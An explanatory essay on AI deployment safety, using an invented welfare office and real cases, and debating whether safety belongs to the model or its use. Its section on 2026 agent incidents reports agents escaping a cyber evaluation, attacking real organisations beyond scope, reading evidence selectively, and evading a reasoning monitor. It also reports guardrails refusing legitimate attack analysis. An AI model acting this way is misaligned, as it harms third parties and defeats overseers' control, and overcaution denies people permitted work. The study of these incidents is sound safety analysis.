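# What counts as a safe deployment of an AI system outside the lab

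## The parts of a deployed AI system and the basic terms of safety

A deployment of an AI system is safe when people can rely on the system where it is used without an unacceptable risk of harm. Good test results are not enough to show that a deployment is safe. When a hospital buys a diagnostic model, for example, what happens to a patient depends on how the model fits in with the hospital's doctors, shift patterns, budget and other software. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) therefore defines safety in terms of use, as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He interprets use broadly enough to include an employer's habit of relying on technology to make up for missing staff.

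Most of the vocabulary comes from the study of accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Systems theory, which studies a whole through the interactions of its parts, was first used in engineering for the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s (Leveson and Thomas, *STPA Handbook*, 2018). Accident researchers later found that disasters were often not caused by a single broken part. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the operators got into trouble because they followed the instructions from their training (Nancy Leveson, *Engineering a Safer World*, 2012). The Therac-25, a hospital radiation machine, killed and injured patients in the 1980s while people who trusted its design discounted the incidents.

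Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applied Leveson's lessons to AI. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that the AI industry has still not learned them (AUC, the area under a curve, is a common score for predictive models). One of their cases is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker aircraft, but the MAX version differed in key ways that pilots were not told about, and fatal accidents followed. None of these machines learned its behaviour from data, so applying the lessons to AI relies partly on analogy. The analogy has some force because much of what went wrong was organisational.

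### An invented welfare office

Imagine a welfare office that decides 100,000 claims a year. A software company has sold it a model that scores every claim against tax and address records and flags 5,000 of them. An officer checks each flagged claim and decides whether to stop payment.

The office is fictional, but the UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) officially documents a live system with the same structure. A classifier scores requests for advance payments and refers the risky ones to an employee, who approves or declines them. The department made 1.4 million advance payments in 2024–25.

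One claimant at the invented office is a cleaner whose employer reports her wages to the tax authority a month late. Her claim and her tax record disagree, so the model flags her, as it was designed to do, even though she is eligible. We can now hold the model fixed and vary everything else.

If the wage data arrived weekly, the mismatch and the flag would both disappear. If it doesn't, what happens to the cleaner still depends on many things that don't change the score on her claim. An interface that displays "wage record may be out of date" encourages the officer to phone, while one that displays a red fraud score encourages the officer to suspend payment. (The British department hides the score. Its staff see no risk rating, are not told that a model made the referral, and receive control cases mixed in with the risky ones.) The officer may or may not ring the employer. The officer's manager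 decides how many files make a day's work and whether the office keeps paying in the meantime. The vendor may or may not have warned its customers about late wage reports. The ministry writes the rules of evidence and perhaps sets a savings target. The cleaner may answer the office's letter the same evening, or may have moved house and never see it. If payment stops, an appeal tribunal that sits within two weeks leaves her with late rent, but one that takes nine months may leave her without a home.

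The whole arrangement is called a sociotechnical system, which is the technology together with the people, procedures, incentives and institutions that determine what it does in practice. Dobbe lists only technical artefacts, human agents and institutions. Kroll and colleagues give a longer list that includes procurement and the choice of metrics. The analyst decides where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the boundary around whatever the designers have some control over, which for the office would include its letters and staffing but not the cleaner's savings or the price of rent. Engineers in this tradition call safety an emergent property of such a system because it arises from how the parts interact.

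Something close to the invented case happened in Britain in 2025. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had piloted a scheme that compared Child Benefit records with airline travel data to find claimants who had moved abroad. The scheme used no learned model. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what changed when the scheme grew. In the pilot, experienced staff first searched the payroll tax system for signs that a claimant still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches before anyone sent a letter. HMRC could not get the experienced staff for the rollout, so it hired temporary staff, judged the payroll check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. People who had travelled to European Economic Area countries now received a 14-page letter with over 70 questions. As in the pilot, HMRC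 stopped payments as soon as it opened an enquiry.

HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries before it paused. Auditors estimated that 38% of the matches it investigated were ineligible claimants, against 54% in the pilot. The two figures are only roughly comparable. HMRC attributes the drop to letting people confirm their eligibility by phone, but the matching had also changed to use five years of travel records instead of one. Even so, the National Audit Office concluded that HMRC had suspended payments for more eligible claimants than it needed to. Two of the three main changes the office listed, the missing check and the longer letter, were unrelated to the matching.

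### Deployment, loss, hazard and risk

Deployment means the use of an AI system where its outputs or actions can affect people outside the team that builds or tests it. For the welfare office, deployment begins when an officer first sees a flag on a real claim, whatever the contract calls that phase. The software company is the provider, which develops or supplies the system, and the office is the deployer, which uses it in its own work. An office that trained its own model would be both provider and deployer.

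When the provider and the deployer are different organisations, each knows things the other may not. For example, the provider knows where the model is weak, and the deployer knows how many of its officers are new. In the Child Benefit scheme, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, matched the data and HMRC acted on the results. HMRC did not have to tell the Home Office when it dropped its payroll check.

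A loss is an outcome that those responsible have decided they must prevent. The welfare office might list three: an eligible claimant loses a benefit, public money goes to someone ineligible, and claimants' records leak. Leveson and Thomas allow the list to include anything unacceptable to any stakeholder. This matters because a list drawn up by the fraud team alone could easily include only overpayment.

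A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a nuclear plant. The wind may determine whether a release of radioactive material reaches a city, but engineers cannot control the wind, so they treat the release as the hazard. In the welfare office, a hazard would be a payment suspended because of a flag nobody has checked. Often this causes no loss, because many flagged claimants are ineligible. It leads to a loss when the claimant is eligible and cannot prove it in time.

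On this definition, a wrong flag from the model is a possible cause of the hazard, not the hazard itself, just as a hydraulic leak is a possible cause of an aircraft leaving the runway. An analyst who lists the wrong flag as the hazard will probably overlook the typing error or the manager's rule that leads to the same suspension. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adopts the same definition for machine-learning systems. Usage varies, though. Habli gives the misreading of a traffic sign in fog as an example of a hazard, whereas Leveson and Thomas would call it a cause.

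Risk combines how likely a loss is with how severe it is. If the office wrongly stops 200 payments a year and restores each one in two days, 200 people go without money for a total of 400 days. If another office with the same model wrongly stops only 20 payments but takes 90 days to restore each, the total is 1,800 days. The second office would look ten times safer if we counted only errors. Even the total number of days understates the harm it does, because people can lose a tenancy after 90 days in a row without money, which rarely happens after two.

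Offices that use these systems can measure some of this. The Department for Work and Pensions reports that requests its model flags and its staff then approve take a median of one day longer than automatic approvals. This is the department's own figure, and a median does not show how long the worst delays are. Habli cautions more generally that risk depends on things that are hard to measure, such as how people will use the tool, so a precise number can be less reliable than it looks.

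### Safety, reliability, security and legality

*Engineering a Safer World* defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. A reliable system can still cause harm. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the leg sensors produced spurious signals, as expected. The onboard software, following its requirements, interpreted these signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

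The cleaner's case has the same structure. The tax feed passes on what employers report, the model flags mismatches, and the officer suspends on a mismatch because the procedure requires it. An inspector who checked each part of the office separately would find nothing wrong.

Conversely, a model whose flags are wrong half the time does little damage to claimants if the office keeps paying them until an officer has seen the evidence, though it wastes a lot of the officer's time. On the same principle, the textbook chapter *Safety* advises treating every machine-learned model as an unreliable component and designing its surroundings so that its mistakes do not cause accidents. Accuracy still matters, because fewer wrong flags mean fewer occasions for harm.

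Security is protection against attackers. Habli separates it from safety by intent, so unintended harm is a safety incident and malicious harm is a security event. By this definition, a gang that works out which answers avoid a flag is a security problem for the office, and the late wage report is a safety problem. The *UMich Aero Lecture* slides, which teach Leveson's approach, instead include intentional losses in safety. This has some merit, because a family whose payment has stopped suffers the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. The case for keeping the terms separate is that attackers study the defences and adapt to them, which doesn't happen with accidental causes such as late wage reports.

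Legality is also separate from safety. HMRC had statutory powers to use the travel data, ran the pilot that the statute requires, and won approval from a cross-government board, but eligible families still lost their payments. A system can also break the law without proof that it harmed anyone. In 2020 The Hague District Court struck down SyRI, a Dutch system that built risk profiles to detect benefit and tax fraud, for violating the European Convention on Human Rights. In the passage that Dobbe quotes, the court objected that the legislation gave no information on which facts could justify a finding of increased risk.

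### From the laboratory to full use

Organisations usually bring a system into use by steps. For the welfare office they would look like this.

| Step | What the office does | Whom the step exposes to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Runs the model on old claims with known outcomes | Nobody's payment; old claimants' personal data |
| Shadow mode | Runs the model on live claims and hides the flags from officers | Nobody's payment; current claimants' personal data |
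| Pilot | Lets officers act on flags for a small group, under close watch | The claimants in that group |
| Limited release | Hands the system to ordinary staff, with a cap on cases | Claimants up to the cap |
| Full use | Runs all 100,000 claims through the model | Every claimant, and most of all the 5,000 whom the model flags |

Other fields also test in stages. Developers of self-driving cars, as *Safety* describes, go from simulation to closed tracks to public roads with a human ready to take over, and the US Food and Drug Administration wants both an offline evaluation and a clinical trial before it approves a novel smart medical device. Each step adds parts of the sociotechnical system. The offline test includes only the model and old data, shadow mode adds current data, and the pilot adds officers and claimants. The earlier steps therefore can't show how an officer reacts to a flag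 or whether a claimant understands the letter.

Amsterdam went through some of these stages with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics of each applicant but not gender, nationality or age. In an offline test in May 2022, the model was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team reweighted the training data until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates. According to the City of Amsterdam, it then ran a pilot on live applications, in which an employee checked those the model flagged. The Pulitzer Center reports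 that the model still showed biases in the pilot, including one against women, and the city dropped it.

The pilot served its purpose, but a pilot is also an experiment on people who need the money. HMRC's pilot suspended payments to 3,656 claimants while HMRC made enquiries. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had asked the city to abandon Smart Check before any live test. It argued that the experiment itself affected citizens' fundamental rights and that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

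A cap on weekly flags limits the damage a fault can do, but it also makes rare faults harder to detect. At full use the welfare office gets about 96 flags a week, so a fault that goes unnoticed for six weeks reaches nearly 580 claimants. With a cap of ten a week, it reaches 60. But if the fault affects one flagged claim in 200, there is roughly a three-in-four chance that none of those 60 cases will show it, and the office will lift the cap without knowing the fault exists. HMRC chose caution for its relaunch in March 2026, limiting new cases to 50 a week at first and then 100. It also called claimants to follow up and gave people a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended anything.

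The steps also lose their value if the system changes between them. HMRC's pilot fairly tested a scheme with experienced staff and an early payroll check. By August 2025 HMRC was running a different scheme, which it had not piloted.

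## Whether safety belongs to the model or to its use

An organisation that runs a pilot hopes to learn something about safety that it could not learn by testing the model alone. Yet much AI safety work concentrates on the model. Before a release, companies red-team the model, which means getting testers to provoke harmful outputs, and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Policymakers have looked for a threshold of training computation above which any model needs special scrutiny. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this kind of work upstream safety. Downstream safety is what traditional engineers do when they assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather.

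People disagree about whether upstream work can ever show that a model is safe and, if it can't, what it is good for.

### The argument from missing context

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that we usually can't even ask a meaningful safety question about a model until we have specified a context for it. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

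1. Whether an output does harm depends on facts about how someone uses it.
2. The model often has no access to those facts.
3. So, with a few exceptions, nobody can settle whether the output is safe by looking at the model alone.
4. So most defences against misuse must lie outside the model.

Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening something harmful. A typical one says a project has an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link. Honest colleagues send emails like that every day. The phishing version is malicious because of the page behind the link, and a criminal who orders the email from a chatbot has no reason to show the chatbot that page. A model that must never write a phishing email would therefore have to refuse to write emails. An email scanner can do better because it can inspect the link.

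The invented welfare office would have the same problem with letters. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an employer's letter confirming that a cleaner earned £900 in March. The letter may save her benefit if the employer asked for it and the figure is right, but it is a forgery if a fraudster did. The two letters could be identical, so the chatbot can't tell which one it is writing, but the officer who receives the letter can ring the employer to check.

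Making the model more truthful wouldn't do much to stop people from using it to mislead others. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Anyone can ask an honest model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later.

Missing context also leads models to refuse legitimate work, such as a victim's analysis of an attack, which involves many of the questions an attacker would ask. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the guardrails of American frontier models hindered the company's attempt to analyse the attack, so it used a model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead.

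The argument is weakest where it moves from the model's lack of context to the claim that defences belong elsewhere. A model that can't tell good requests from bad ones can still refuse both, and sometimes it should. Suppose one in every 10,000 requests for some kind of help is malicious. Refusing them all makes sense only if answering the malicious one would do more harm than answering the other 9,999 would do good. That obviously isn't true of ordinary emails, but Narayanan and Kapoor think refusing everything is worthwhile for nude images. They originally listed non-consensual intimate images as an exception to their rule, until a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether anyone consented. They then reclassified these images as a case of missing context in which developers can reasonably choose a blanket refusal anyway.

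The harm in that calculation should include only what the model adds, because a refusal achieves little if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor call this added harm the marginal risk and recommend assessing it separately for each type of misuse. In 2024 they judged that information about making pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Somebody has to repeat that judgement for every more capable model, so it can't support a permanent rule about where the defence belongs.

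Moving defences away from the model also changes who pays for them. In the welfare office, officers spend time checking wage letters, and no chatbot company pays for that time. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this problem and think developers should bear some of the costs, but they say the law has no way to require this.

Their essay is mainly about misuse, which they take to include students cheating on homework as well as crime. They think the reasoning also applies, less strongly, to many accidents and biased outputs, but they don't work it out for those cases. They say it makes sense to study the model when people rely too much on wrong legal or medical advice. They also accept that some outputs, above all AI-generated child sexual abuse material, are bad however they are used. The argument doesn't apply in those cases, and they want developers to train models to refuse.

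### Safety as an emergent property

Nancy Leveson reaches a similar conclusion about engineered systems, but her argument doesn't depend on a malicious user. "Safety is a system property, not a component property," she writes in *Engineering a Safer World*, as quoted in the blog post *System safety engineering* (2014). She has in mind accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. According to the engineering magazine Control, she has said that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", and that engineers should treat safety as a problem of control.

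The Therac-25 radiation machine shows what she means. It reused software from the Therac-20, an earlier machine on which that software had not injured anyone. The Therac-20 had separate hardware interlocks that could block a dangerous dose, while the Therac-25 relied on the software to do this. Nobody could have told from the shared code alone which machine would kill people. Researchers have since studied a similar situation in Kenyan clinics, where the organisation changed but the AI model stayed the same.

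Leveson's argument is about how losses come about, so it would apply even to a model that knew everything relevant. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument loses force if the model knows more, because it is about what a model can know. For example, the welfare office's model might correctly find that a family receives £10 a week too much, but the office's payment software can't reduce a benefit, only stop it. If the officer follows the procedure, the family loses its whole income, even though the model had all the facts it needed and nobody misused anything.

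The difference also affects what counts as evidence. A test score is usually an average over cases, whereas Kroll and colleagues define a safety claim as a claim that the system will avoid losses in every state of the system and its surroundings that the analysts foresaw. One counterexample refutes such a claim. A component's test score cannot establish it, because many of those states involve things outside the component, such as payment software that can only stop a benefit.

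Leveson's point is that a good model is not enough for safety, but the model still makes a difference. The Therac-25's software contained errors, and correcting them would have prevented some of the overdoses. Similarly, manufacturers test brakes even though brakes alone don't make a car safe.

### What a model brings to every deployment

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024), a short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees that many safety measures belong in the system or its context. But it argues that others work best when applied to the model, and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful.

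The case for building safeguards into the model is clearest when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, for anyone to download. The developer then can't monitor what people ask the model or suspend their accounts. One remaining option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that this was effective for open-weight models of proteins but "not necessarily durable", meaning that a user might undo it with further training.

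A fault in a widely used model also spreads further than a bad procedure in one office. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) compares one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice. If 300 welfare offices bought the same flawed scoring model, the provider could correct it once for all of them, and it would be odd to insist that each office design its own protection first.

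Dangerous abilities spread in the same way. In one of AISI's simulations, a model has to break into a company network that has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did this in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The comparison is imperfect because a set-up error started both Astra models further inside the network than AISI intended, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result also doesn't show that they could get past a capable security team. Still, a company that installs such a model to sort invoices also installs its ability to attack networks, and has to rely on safeguards to keep that ability from being used.

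### The agent incidents of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mostly about chatbots, which answered what a user typed. An agent is a model that also acts, for instance by running programs and browsing the web, sometimes for many hours. It can learn a lot about its situation as it works. A determined criminal can still lie to it or hide things from it. But in an accident, there may be nobody hiding anything, and the agent may already have the relevant evidence. Several incidents in 2026 were of this kind.

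The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, which later confirmed that they had escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists this among several such cases, including a later one at Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

OpenAI set up a hacking exercise with barriers that didn't hold. The agents crossed those barriers and attacked an outside company that wasn't part of the exercise. Both the set-up and the agents' behavior therefore contributed to the breach.

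In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises that an outside partner had built. Anthropic has published an assessment of the causes. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. They weren't told which systems were in scope, and the evaluators had switched off the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and in July it described the three it then knew about as closer to operational failures.

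It has since withdrawn that description. For three of the four incidents, its researchers restarted the models from particular points in the records, changed the evidence the models saw, and checked whether they still attacked.

| Model | What it did with signs that the target was real | What happened in the re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed | Clearer signs of reality barely changed its actions; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
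| An internal research model | Checked, wrongly concluded that it was on a replica of the internet, then realised the mistake and stopped | It went on attacking in most re-runs, so the stop may have been luck |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Identified a real company but assumed that the exercise included it | It attacked significantly less often when given clues that it had no authorisation |

Opus 4.7's case is closest to the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe. The model lacked a fact about authorisation, and supplying it improved the model's behaviour. Mythos 5 is harder to fit into their argument, because it had plenty of evidence and carried on. Anthropic attributes this to recklessness and to "biased reasoning", meaning that the model read evidence selectively in favour of finishing the task. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same pieces of evidence without the preceding history were much more likely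 to read them as signs of a real system.

Because the three tasks differed, Anthropic also simulated the Mythos 5 situation and tested other models in it. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 about 30%. With the set-up held constant, the choice of model made a large difference. This result calls for caution because the company was assessing its own products, and because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, is due to investigate independently.

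We can ask which changes would have prevented the harm. Looking for the model's percentage of the blame would be a mistake, a bit like asking how much of a field's area comes from its length. By Anthropic's own account, isolation would have prevented the harm in all four of its incidents. A more careful model might have prevented it in some of them.

Better instructions are not always enough. In late July, AISI found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet during 122 runs of two cyber challenges. Some of these targeted real people. The institute's technical report, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, says that the attempts failed and caused no harm that it knows of. Unlike Anthropic's partner, AISI had connected the agents to the internet on purpose, so that they could download tools. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for two of the 19 instances, says that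 the instructions listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. AISI had also disabled Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, to measure its underlying ability. AISI's choices therefore made the actions possible, but missing instructions can't explain everything the agents did.

Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports AISI's broader conclusion that harm may now arise when capable agents exceed their authority inside a research setting, as well as when people deliberately misuse a public model. An argument that is mainly about misuse can't cover the first kind of harm.

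The incidents also complicate the advice to put defences outside the model, because an outside defence can depend on how the model behaves. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents. Its live monitors reliably caught behaviour of this kind, and the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model wrote so often that the target was simulated that the monitor treated it as true. The welfare office would have a similar problem if a supervisor checked suspensions by reading only the officer's own account of them.

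### How far a tendency belongs to the model

Capabilities are fairly stable from one setting to another. A model that can break into a hardened network keeps that ability when it is used to process invoices. Tendencies, meaning what a model is likely to do, vary much more with the situation.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues measured some of this variation for AISI in *Propensity Inference*. They put 23 models into 11 simulated environments and randomly switched 12 features of the situation on and off across more than 600,000 runs. Some features would matter to a model pursuing goals of its own, such as a conflict between its aims and those of its operators. Others were incidental, such as the date of the scenario, or were plain instructions. According to AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, each group explained about half of the changes in behaviour. A conflict of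 goals multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%. Telling the model not to do anything humans would disapprove of also had a large effect.

AISI warns that choosing different features might have given a different split. The study varied the surroundings, so it doesn't measure how much of the behaviour comes from the model. But how a model responds to its surroundings depends partly on the model. More capable models seemed to react more strongly to goal conflicts, with wide variation between models.

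In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of its simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI presents this as a direct comparison, but Help Net Security's account doesn't establish that every condition was identical. In OpenAI's own tests, however, Sol "went beyond the authorized target" 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to figures that the security company Socket quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work.

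Both sets of results could be right, although OpenAI has an interest in a good result. The tests differed, and a model may keep to its limits in office work but break them in a hacking exercise. AISI's set-up may also have affected the results. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Sol never asked. A comparison of how well the two models behave therefore has to specify the kind of work and who answers the models' questions.

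### Assessing a model before any deployment

Even if safety depends on use, the incidents are a good reason to assess a model before anyone has decided how to use it. An evaluation with access to the open internet can affect people outside the team that runs it, so it is already a deployment, even if the laboratory doesn't call it one. Somebody has to judge beforehand what the model could do if it got out of the test environment.

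In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August while Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its risk framework. After concluding that Astra did meet the threshold, OpenAI said it needed safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model, during development as well as before deployment.

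Narayanan and Kapoor's position is compatible with this. They want red teaming to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, not to show whether a model can be misused, since they think any model can be. An early warning is useful only if it comes before the model is widely available. They would have outsiders lead the work, because a developer that found a dangerous ability it couldn't remove would have to admit to releasing a model that has it.

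Testing a model on its own can show that it is able to break into a system, since one success is enough, but no number of harmless runs can show that it will behave well everywhere. Such a test can therefore justify withholding the model or restricting who uses it, but not the claim that a particular deployment is safe. Anthropic's pre-release auditing gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that of Mythos 5. The company had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and couldn't be solved within its scope. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model's most worrying behaviour appeared only in monitored use inside the company, after a 24-hour review. The institute still considers evaluation before deployment necessary, but wants control to rest mainly on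 staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

How much an assessor can learn by testing a model before deployment depends on what the model can do. The welfare office's scoring model only produces a number, so an assessor learns most by looking at how the office uses it. Suppose the office replaces it with an agent that reads tax records, writes to claimants and recommends suspensions. If the office doesn't give the agent access to the payment system, it matters much less how the agent would use that access. But this works only if the agent can't get the access for itself, and someone has to test the model to find that out.

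## Which harms count and how much risk is acceptable

Habli defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Whoever applies this definition has to decide what should count as harm and how much risk is acceptable. A pilot or a model test can show how often something goes wrong, but it can't settle either question.

Engineering standards differ on which harms count and who decides how much risk is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares several. ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts". It limits harm to physical injury or damage to persons. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property, animals and the environment. Under UL 4600, the people who write the safety case, a structured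 argument that a system is safe for a stated use, decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Risk of what

For decades safety engineers worked to prevent physical harm to people and property, and later to the environment. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) explains that this focus served engineers well because investigators can count injuries, hardly anyone disputes that injuries are bad, and older machines couldn't do much damage of other kinds.

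At the invented welfare office, an engineer who counted only physical injuries would find almost nothing to prevent, even though the cleaner who waits nine months for her appeal may lose her home.

A narrow definition of harm also misses problems on the road. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. A robotaxi that stops because it can't handle a situation may avoid a crash but block a fire engine. Nobody has definitively shown that these incidents hurt anyone, but a delayed fire engine raises the risk for whoever is waiting for it. Koopman and Widen therefore want "loss" to cover harmful effects on the rest of society.

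Many researchers and public bodies also count social and political harms. Shelby and colleagues, whose work Fearnley and colleagues survey, list stereotyping, withholding opportunities or resources from marginalised groups, and services that fail more often for some groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, includes the erosion of democratic institutions. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argue that unchecked digital technologies serve power and profit at the expense of rights, justice and democracy, so making advanced AI safe has to include protecting those values.

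The appeal of this is clear at the welfare office. A wrongful refusal costs the cleaner income and may leave her anxious or ashamed. If most refusals fall on one group, they can deepen that group's poverty. If an agency wrongly treats thousands of families as fraudsters, as the Dutch tax authority did over childcare benefits, people may stop trusting it with their claims.

Fearnley and colleagues would count psychological harm as well as physical harm in judging safety, but they assign social, political and economic harms to a broader field they call ethical AI. They define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. This includes even passing frustration, although a system that causes some of it can still be safe if the risk is acceptable. They point out that Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 already defines harm as "physical or psychological". One of their examples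 is Dora, an automated assistant that holds clinical consultations with patients by telephone. Researchers who studied it warned that clinicians might burn out sooner if Dora handled all the easy cases and they saw only the hard ones. This could harm patients too, because exhausted clinicians make more mistakes.

Critics of a wider definition of safety object partly on practical grounds. Widespread discrimination or the decline of an institution can take years and depends on politics and economics as well as on software, so an assessor can't determine the risk from a system's outputs. Critics also worry that the word will come to cover too much. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this with asking the US agency that protects workers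 from injury to prevent workplace discrimination as well. Discrimination has its own laws and enforcers, and a safety assessment might only duplicate their work.

The practical objection doesn't apply to lost income, which is much easier to measure than distress. The welfare office knows which days it stopped and restored each payment. If economic harm were classed only under ethical AI, the cleaner's missing rent would count as a safety harm only to the extent that it upset her, which seems backwards.

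British regulators sort risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* they can do this even when the risks can't be quantified. In 1993, for example, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, assessed the crowds at Pinner Fair, which brings about 50,000 people into the centre of a London suburb. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) describes how HSE staff watched the fair, compared it with good practice elsewhere and ranked each risk on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high". The organisers made changes, and a year later HSE found significant improvements.

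Covering unfair treatment in a safety assessment would not simply duplicate discrimination law, because the law mostly helps people after somebody has treated them badly, whereas the assessment is supposed to prevent it. The law also tends to protect particular characteristics, such as sex, race and disability, which don't usually include having an employer who reports wages late.

The objection is stronger for damage to institutions. One welfare office can't estimate what its mistakes do to public trust in government. It would be sensible for the office to count every loss that its decisions cause and its staff could prevent, including lost income and the unequal distribution of refusals. The ministry can consider the wider effects, because it sees all the offices. HSE divides the work similarly. It usually expects employers to assess only their own activities, but its assessments for new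 regulations can cover effects on society.

### Four tests of acceptable risk

After deciding what counts as a loss, the office has to decide how much risk of that loss to allow. Four tests are common.

An absolute limit is a maximum that no benefit can justify exceeding. Britain's Health Protection Agency recommended limiting the risk from a single radioactive waste site to 1 in 100,000 a year. The limit applies to a person who represents the more highly exposed part of the population, so low risks to people who live far away can't offset high risks to neighbours. AI companies have been slower to commit to specific limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one provider at 4% for setting a risk tolerance, because the provider promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word.

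British health and safety law relies mainly on a different test, which requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In 1949 the Court of Appeal described it as a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the money, time and trouble needed to avert it on the other. The scales favour safety, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains. An employer has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If the measure costs C and prevents harm worth B, the employer may leave it out only when

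C > k × B

where k is greater than 1. HSE gives no fixed value for k, but it allows a larger one when the risk is larger to begin with. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. Inspectors rarely need the calculation, because in most cases they can compare the employer's precautions with recognised good practice. A new technology may have no such practice to compare with.

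On its own, the requirement to make a risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) could permit a terrible risk that was very expensive to reduce. British practice therefore often combines ALARP with limits. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues) describes a scheme in which the highest risks are unacceptable, the lowest are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are ALARP. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) proposes that organisations using complex models in safety-critical work should document both that the remaining risk is tolerable and that reducing it further would be disproportionate.

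*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) suggests that ALARP (reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable") could also help with advanced AI, where even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to make the risk infinite. It is hard to see how, because if the risk is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to reducing it, and the developer has to adopt every safety measure anyone can think of. A developer who wants to use ALARP for catastrophes first has to put a finite value on them.

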